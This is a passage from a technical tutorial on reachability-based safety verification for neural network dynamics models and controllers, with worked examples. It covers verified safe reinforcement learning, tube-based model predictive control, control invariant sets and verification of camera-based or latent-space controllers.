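Further splitting can settle an undecided case, but it can't reverse either of the other verdicts, because both are proofs about the model. Some cases stay undecided on any grid. For example, if every value above 1 is unsafe, this model is safe, but the bound $1 + s/4$ is always more than 1. Splitting on the ReLUs instead would settle this case, because the resulting set is exact.

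A safe verdict applies to the real system only if the engineer first widens the reachable tube by the model error. The engineer also needs to check an unsafe verdict by replaying the trajectory on the real system or a trusted simulator.

### How a reachability penalty changes the verdicts

A reachability penalty shrinks the enclosures, so fewer cases should stay undecided. Whether the new verdicts are right depends on why the enclosures shrank.

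Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can get as far as 1.0 from its starting point. The table gives made-up figures for three models of the robot and two positions of the wall.

| Model | Furthest point the model reaches | Enclosure extends to | Wall at 1.2 | Wall at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.0 | 1.5 | Undecided | Unsafe |
| Penalty, tighter bounds | 1.0 | 1.1 | Safe | Unsafe |
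| Penalty, too much contraction | 0.6 | 0.9 | Safe | Safe |

Both penalised models settle the undecided case correctly. But the over-contracting model also gives a safe verdict for the wall at 0.95, which the real robot can hit.

Tighter bounds alone can't turn an unsafe verdict into a safe one, because the trajectory that enters the unsafe region still exists. An engineer can therefore save every unsafe trajectory found before the penalised training and replay the same starting states and actions on the new model. If one of them no longer enters the unsafe region, the model's predictions have changed. Comparing the new prediction with the real system then shows whether training corrected an exaggerated motion or suppressed a real one.

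Shen and Chou don't report how many safety verdicts their penalty changes.

When training instead changes the controller and leaves the dynamics model fixed, an unsafe case can become safe because the controller now steers away from the obstacle. If the dynamics model is accurate, this is a real improvement.

### Training controllers that a verifier can prove safe

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers with reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error to earn a higher reward, such as for getting closer to a goal. They add a loss computed from reachable sets so that a verifier can prove the controller safe for the first $K$ steps from every state in a chosen initial region. They represent the dynamics with a fixed ReLU network.

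Their bound loss measures overlap with the unsafe region instead of the size of the enclosure. For an obstacle that occupies the interval from $a$ to $b$, and an enclosure from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$C = \max(u - a,\, 0) \cdot \max(b - l,\, 0)$$

If the obstacle runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and the enclosure from 0.3 to 0.55, the loss is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Moving the whole enclosure down by 0.05 reduces the loss to zero without changing the enclosure's width. A width penalty would not change after this move, and would keep shrinking enclosures that were already clear of the obstacle.

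The training objective is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss plus $\lambda$ times the bound loss. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ in proportion to the ratio of the two losses, up to a maximum, so the bound term keeps its influence when only a small overlap is left.

#### The curriculum

Training starts from a controller that an existing safe reinforcement-learning method has already trained. The algorithm cuts the initial region into boxes, mainly along the coordinates that affect the safety check most. It then works through the horizon:

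1. Bound the state at step $k$ from every box, and find the boxes whose enclosures overlap an unsafe region.
2. Train on those boxes until none overlap or the phase reaches its limit on training rounds.
3. Store the boxes whose enclosures came close to an unsafe region, along with the step number.
4. Move on to a later step, and keep training on the stored boxes too.

The stored boxes matter because a change that makes step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe again.

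Bounding the whole horizon jointly would take too much memory, so the method bounds several steps at once, puts a box around the result, and starts the next block from that box. It backpropagates only through the last block. On one box of the lane-following task with a horizon of 20 steps, this cut the time for 20 training epochs from 185.5 to 24.8 seconds. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with a horizon of eight steps, it cut the time from 403.6 to 49.9 seconds.

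The drawback is that the gradient leaves out the controller's effect on the earlier blocks. In the scalar example of backpropagation through a tube, the first of three steps contributed more than half of the gradient. Wu and colleagues rely on the earlier bounds being fairly tight by the time training reaches the later steps.

Another reason they advance several steps at a time is that a controller can be safe at step $k$ while steering the system straight towards an obstacle, and then no small change to the controller will make step $k+1$ safe.

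#### Several controllers for one region

After the curriculum, some starting states may still lack a safety proof. Wu and colleagues group these states by the constraint they might violate, such as a collision with a particular obstacle, and fine-tune a copy of the controller for each group. They repeat this until every starting state has a controller with a proof. At run time, the software looks up the initial state and uses the matching controller.

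One controller was enough for lane following. On the other four tasks, a single controller was provably safe from 99.0%, 97.6%, 96.9% and 74.7% of the initial region. The lowest figure is for the three-dimensional quadrotor, so the extra controllers matter most there.

#### What they proved

The table compares the method with six other safe reinforcement-learning methods. The last column gives the largest share of the initial region from which any of those six could be proved safe over the full $K$ steps. Every dynamics network has two hidden layers.

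| Task | State coordinates | ReLUs per layer | Proved steps $K$ | Best other method: steps | Best other method: share at $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 8 | 99.8% |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 10 | 50 | 13 | 82.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 14 | 60.4% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 6 | 50 | 8 | 57.1% |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 41.1% |

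On lane following, the gain is tenfold in step count but smaller in the last column, which shows how much of the initial region is provably safe. The step counts require a proof for the whole region, so one small part that can't be verified can reduce a method's count to 7 even when 99.8% of the region is provably safe for 80 steps. On the quadrotors, the gap is large by both measures. The other methods didn't train against the verifier's bounds, so some of their verification failures come from loose bounds rather than unsafe controllers.

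Wu and colleagues also simulated ten million starting states per task, from which we can estimate the share of the initial region that falls under each of the three verdicts. The approximate shares for the 2D quadrotor with fixed obstacles over 50 steps are as follows.

| Training method | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training (PPO-Lag) | 0% | 16.6% | 83.4% |
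| Model-based with adaptive penalty (CAP) | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Estimated reachability (RESPO) | 60.4% | 0.1% | 39.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The CAP controller was almost always safe in simulation, but the verifier could not prove it safe from any part of the region. Most of the gain over CAP therefore comes from making safe behaviour provable, while the gain over PPO-Lag also includes fewer collisions.

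Provable safety substantially reduced the reward only in lane following, where the provably safe controllers earned 214, compared with 383 for the best other method. On the 3D quadrotor they earned 122 compared with 145, and in the vehicle-avoidance task they earned the highest reward.

The proved horizons are short in real time. Both quadrotor models use steps of 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 seconds. The moving obstacles also travel very little in that time. In the 2D quadrotor task, the fastest one covers about 0.03 units in 50 steps, roughly a third of its width.

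The dynamics networks are tiny, and the proofs treat them as exact. Allowing for model error would shorten the provable horizons further.

Safety over $K$ steps doesn't imply safety afterwards. One of the comparison methods kept 99.9% of the 2D quadrotor's initial region free of observed violations for 50 steps, but only 84.5% for 500. Wu and colleagues found no violations by their own controllers over 500 steps, but their proof covers only the first $K$ steps, and the evidence after that comes from samples. They could extend the proof indefinitely if every trajectory were back in the initial region at step $K$, because the software could then choose a controller again and the same proof would apply.

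### Planning with reachable sets

Wu and colleagues do all their verification before the robot moves, whereas Shen and Chou compute tubes while it is moving and use them to choose its next actions. Shen and Chou use model predictive control, in which a planner optimises a sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the planner replans from the newly measured state.

The planner samples many action sequences and gives each one a score:

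$$O = \sum_t \Big[\, c(\hat{x}_t, u_t) + C \max\big(0,\, -G(R_t)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary cost of the predicted trajectory, such as its distance from the goal. In the second term, $G$ measures how well the enclosure at step $t$ meets a requirement. For example, $G$ can be the gap between the enclosure and an obstacle, which is negative if they overlap, or it can limit the enclosure's size. $C$ sets the strength of the penalty.

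The GPU computes the tubes for many candidate sequences in parallel. In the last round, the planner can also adjust the best sequence by gradient descent to shrink its tube further. The planner then passes the first few actions and predicted states to a neural controller, which turns them into detailed commands.

Because the tube enters the score as a penalty, the plan with the lowest score can still be unsafe. Suppose a direct route scores 10 before the penalty and its enclosure overlaps an obstacle by 0.03 at one step, while a detour scores 10.4 and has no overlap. With $C = 10$, the direct route's score rises to 10.3, and the planner still chooses it. With $C = 20$, it rises to 10.6, so the planner chooses the detour. If safety must be guaranteed, the robot must check that the chosen plan has no overlap and have a safe fallback in case every candidate fails.

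The guarantee also covers only the uncertainty from the current state estimate. The tube doesn't account for a gust that arrives halfway through the plan unless the engineer adds a disturbance at each step. Replanning helps in practice by starting a new tube from a new measurement. Shen and Chou suggest adding calibrated bounds to account for errors in the learned model.

#### Simulation results

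Shen and Chou tested the planner on their block-pushing task, with a forbidden area, and their quadrotor task, with a spherical obstacle. The planning models are the small ones described earlier, with five and three state coordinates respectively.

The experiments disturbed both the planner and the low-level controller, by up to 0.05 and 0.015 for the block and up to 0.3 and 0.1 for the quadrotor. They compared three combinations:

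- models trained with the reachability penalty, and a planner that uses tubes
- the same models with an ordinary planner
- models trained without the penalty, and an ordinary planner

With little or no disturbance, all three had similar success rates. Under large disturbances, the full method succeeded more often than the others, and the combination without either change did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. Shen and Chou show the success rates only in a chart, so the exact gain is hard to state.

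The middle combination partly separates the effects of training and planning. Comparing it with the full method shows what the tubes add to models trained with the penalty, and comparing it with the third combination shows what the penalty adds under an ordinary planner. But no experiment combines the tube-based planner with models trained without the penalty, so the results don't show whether tube-based planning needs penalised training. The wider tubes of these models might close off gaps that the robot could safely use, or the planner might still avoid most collisions.

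Better control may explain part of the quadrotor result. The penalty can also train the low-level controller, and for the quadrotor it does so using the known equations of motion. A smaller tube there can mean that the controller actually brings disturbed trajectories back together, which would help any planner even if its predictions were no better.

In one block-pushing failure, the ordinary planner with the unpenalised model moved the pusher so close to the block that it accidentally knocked the block off course, and the robot could not recover. The predicted path was clear of the block, but the margin was too small for the disturbance. A tube around that path would show the possible contact before the robot moved.

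#### On a real robot arm

Shen and Chou also ran the block-pushing planner on a Kuka iiwa, an industrial robot arm. The planner replanned about 10 times a second, or 5 times with gradient refinement, which is fast enough for smooth motion in the task. This is the clearest evidence that tubes can be computed during operation.

The paper describes its hardware evaluation as qualitative. The evaluation shows a successful run but gives no success rate or comparison with an ordinary planner, so it doesn't show that the method makes a real robot safer. The paper also lists dynamics with many contacts as a remaining difficulty, and pushing a block depends on contact.

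### Extending a finite-horizon check to all time

A planner can find a safe plan now and still lead the robot somewhere from which no safe plan exists. Consider the model $x' = 1.1x + u$, with actions between −0.05 and 0.05 and safe states between −1 and 1. From $x = 0.6$, the best action is always −0.05, which gives

$$x_t = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.1^t$$

After 10 steps the state is 0.76, so a 10-step safety check passes, but at step 17 the state reaches 1.005. No controller could have prevented this, because the state was already too far out at the start.

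The states from which a controller can keep the system safe forever range from −0.5 to 0.5. They form a control invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some allowed action leads to another state in the set. The planner can choose any action that keeps the state inside this set, whereas the invariant sets of the certified neural ODEs described earlier depend on one fixed controller.

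*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* computes such sets for ReLU dynamics models. The algorithm covers the safe region with boxes, and repeatedly removes those from which it can't guarantee a return to the remaining set. It treats each box as follows:

1. Bound the next state over the whole box and all allowed actions, using interval arithmetic. If the result misses the remaining set, remove the box.
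2. Otherwise, use a mixed-integer program to look for a single action that sends the entire box into the remaining set. If there is one, keep the box.
3. If there is none, split the box and try again, down to a minimum size. Remove the smallest boxes that still fail.

When a full pass removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant. Every earlier pass removes at least one of finitely many boxes, so the algorithm always stops. Loose bounds can make it discard safe states, or even leave an empty set, but they can't make it keep an unsafe state. The program in the second step also supplies an action for every remaining box, so the result includes a working controller.

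#### A lane-keeping example

The paper's example is a car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide, driving at 6 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The state's two coordinates describe the car's lateral position and heading. The dynamics network has 8 units in its first hidden layer and 4 in its second, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

With steering limited to 5 degrees and a grid of 1,024 boxes, the algorithm stopped at iteration 27, against a theoretical maximum of 1,025. It solved 5,478 mixed-integer programs at an average of 0.077 seconds each, or about seven minutes of solver time. A grid twice as fine in each direction took 48 iterations and gave a larger invariant set. With the steering limit raised to 20 degrees, every box in the safe region passed.

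The planner then needs only one extra constraint, which keeps the next state in the invariant set. If the car starts inside the set, a valid plan exists at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. The planner planned five steps ahead and solved each problem in 0.0074 seconds on average, well within the 0.1-second time step.

The same invariant set could provide a fallback for a tube-based planner. If a proposed action keeps every possible next state in the set, the robot can take it. Otherwise, the robot can use the stored action for its current box, if the state estimate is accurate enough to place it in one box.

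The main limit is the number of state coordinates. A grid with 32 divisions per coordinate has 1,024 boxes in two dimensions but about $10^{18}$ in twelve. Each mixed-integer program grows only linearly with the number of neurons and coordinates, but there can still be too many boxes to check. Wu and colleagues could handle a 12-coordinate quadrotor because their finite-horizon method had to cover only a small initial region.

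The guarantee again covers only the network. In sampled comparisons with the car's equations, the network's error stayed below $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. If this is the squared error used in training, the predicted state could be wrong by about 1.1 centimetres, almost a quarter of a grid box's side. The paper leaves model error to future work.

A small model error can invalidate a safety proof near the boundary. If the true coefficient in the scalar example is 1.12 instead of 1.1, the largest invariant set runs only from −0.417 to 0.417. States between 0.417 and 0.5 are provably safe in the model but eventually become unsafe in reality. One remedy is to require every box to land inside the remaining set by a margin at least as large as the model error.

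### Controllers that see through a camera

All the controllers so far receive the state as a short list of numbers. A camera-based controller receives thousands of pixels, so the verifier also needs a model of the images the camera could produce in each state. A learned image generator can serve as this model. The verifier then bounds the images for a box of states, the controller's actions for those images, and the resulting next states.

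An image also depends on things outside the state, such as lighting and the texture of the road. A stochastic generator represents them with latent variables, which are extra inputs whose values are not measured. A deterministic generator has no such inputs, so it produces one image per state.

Suppose the controller's action is $u = -0.4x + 0.1z$, where $z$ stands for lighting and lies between −1 and 1. With the dynamics $x' = 0.9x + u$, the closed loop is

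$$x' = 0.5x + 0.1z$$

If $x$ starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the next state's range has width 0.3. Without $z$, its width is 0.1 and shrinks towards zero over later steps.

Latent variables may not correspond to anything real, which is the argument for removing them. The verifier has to allow for every value of $z$, including combinations that produce images no camera would record, and this can make the tube too wide to prove anything. The argument for keeping them is that lighting varies, and verification with a generator that shows every road at noon doesn't show how the controller behaves at dusk.

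Some of this disagreement is about where to account for the variation. A deterministic generator still needs an error bound, and the most useful one compares the controller's action on the real image with its action on the generated image. If lighting can change the action by 0.1, the verifier must include this error in the action, and the next state's range again has width 0.3. The deterministic tube is narrower only if the error is smaller than the variation the latent variables would allow, or if a statistical bound is enough.

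The reachable set also depends on how quickly the hidden conditions change. Lighting may stay constant for a whole run, but a simple verifier lets $z$ take a new value at every step. For a controller that overshoots, with $x' = -0.5x + 0.1z$, the state's range eventually has width 0.13 if $z$ is constant and 0.4 if it can change at every step. To get the narrower bound, the verifier has to use the same symbol for $z$ throughout the tube.

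### Verification in a latent space

Another way to handle images or other large states is to compute the tube in a smaller space. An autoencoder's encoder $q$ compresses the state $x$ into a few latent coordinates, and its decoder $D$ reconstructs the state from them. A learned model $g$ predicts the next latent coordinates. The verifier can bound $g$ over many steps and decode the enclosures at the end.

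For this to prove anything about the full state, three conditions must hold:

1. The first latent enclosure contains $q(x)$ for every possible starting state $x$.
2. At every step, the encoding of the real next state differs from $g(q(x))$ by at most $\delta$.
3. The reconstruction $D(q(x))$ differs from $x$ by at most $r$ in each coordinate.

The second and third conditions must hold for every state the system may visit during the run and for the actions it takes. If the verifier adds $\delta$ to the latent enclosure at every step, the enclosure always contains the encoding of the real state. Decoding it and adding $r$ then gives an enclosure of the full state.

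Suppose $g(z) = 0.9z$, the initial latent radius is 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$. The radius stays at 0.1, because each step shrinks it by 0.01 and the error adds 0.01 back. If the decoder magnifies distances by a factor of at most 3 and $r = 0.05$, the full state is within 0.35 of its decoded centre. Leaving out both errors would give 0.22 after three steps, and we could wrongly conclude that the system stays within a limit of 0.3.

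The third condition is especially hard to meet for images. An autoencoder can have a small average error and still erase a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels. If the erased detail determines whether a state is safe, tightening in the latent space cannot recover it.
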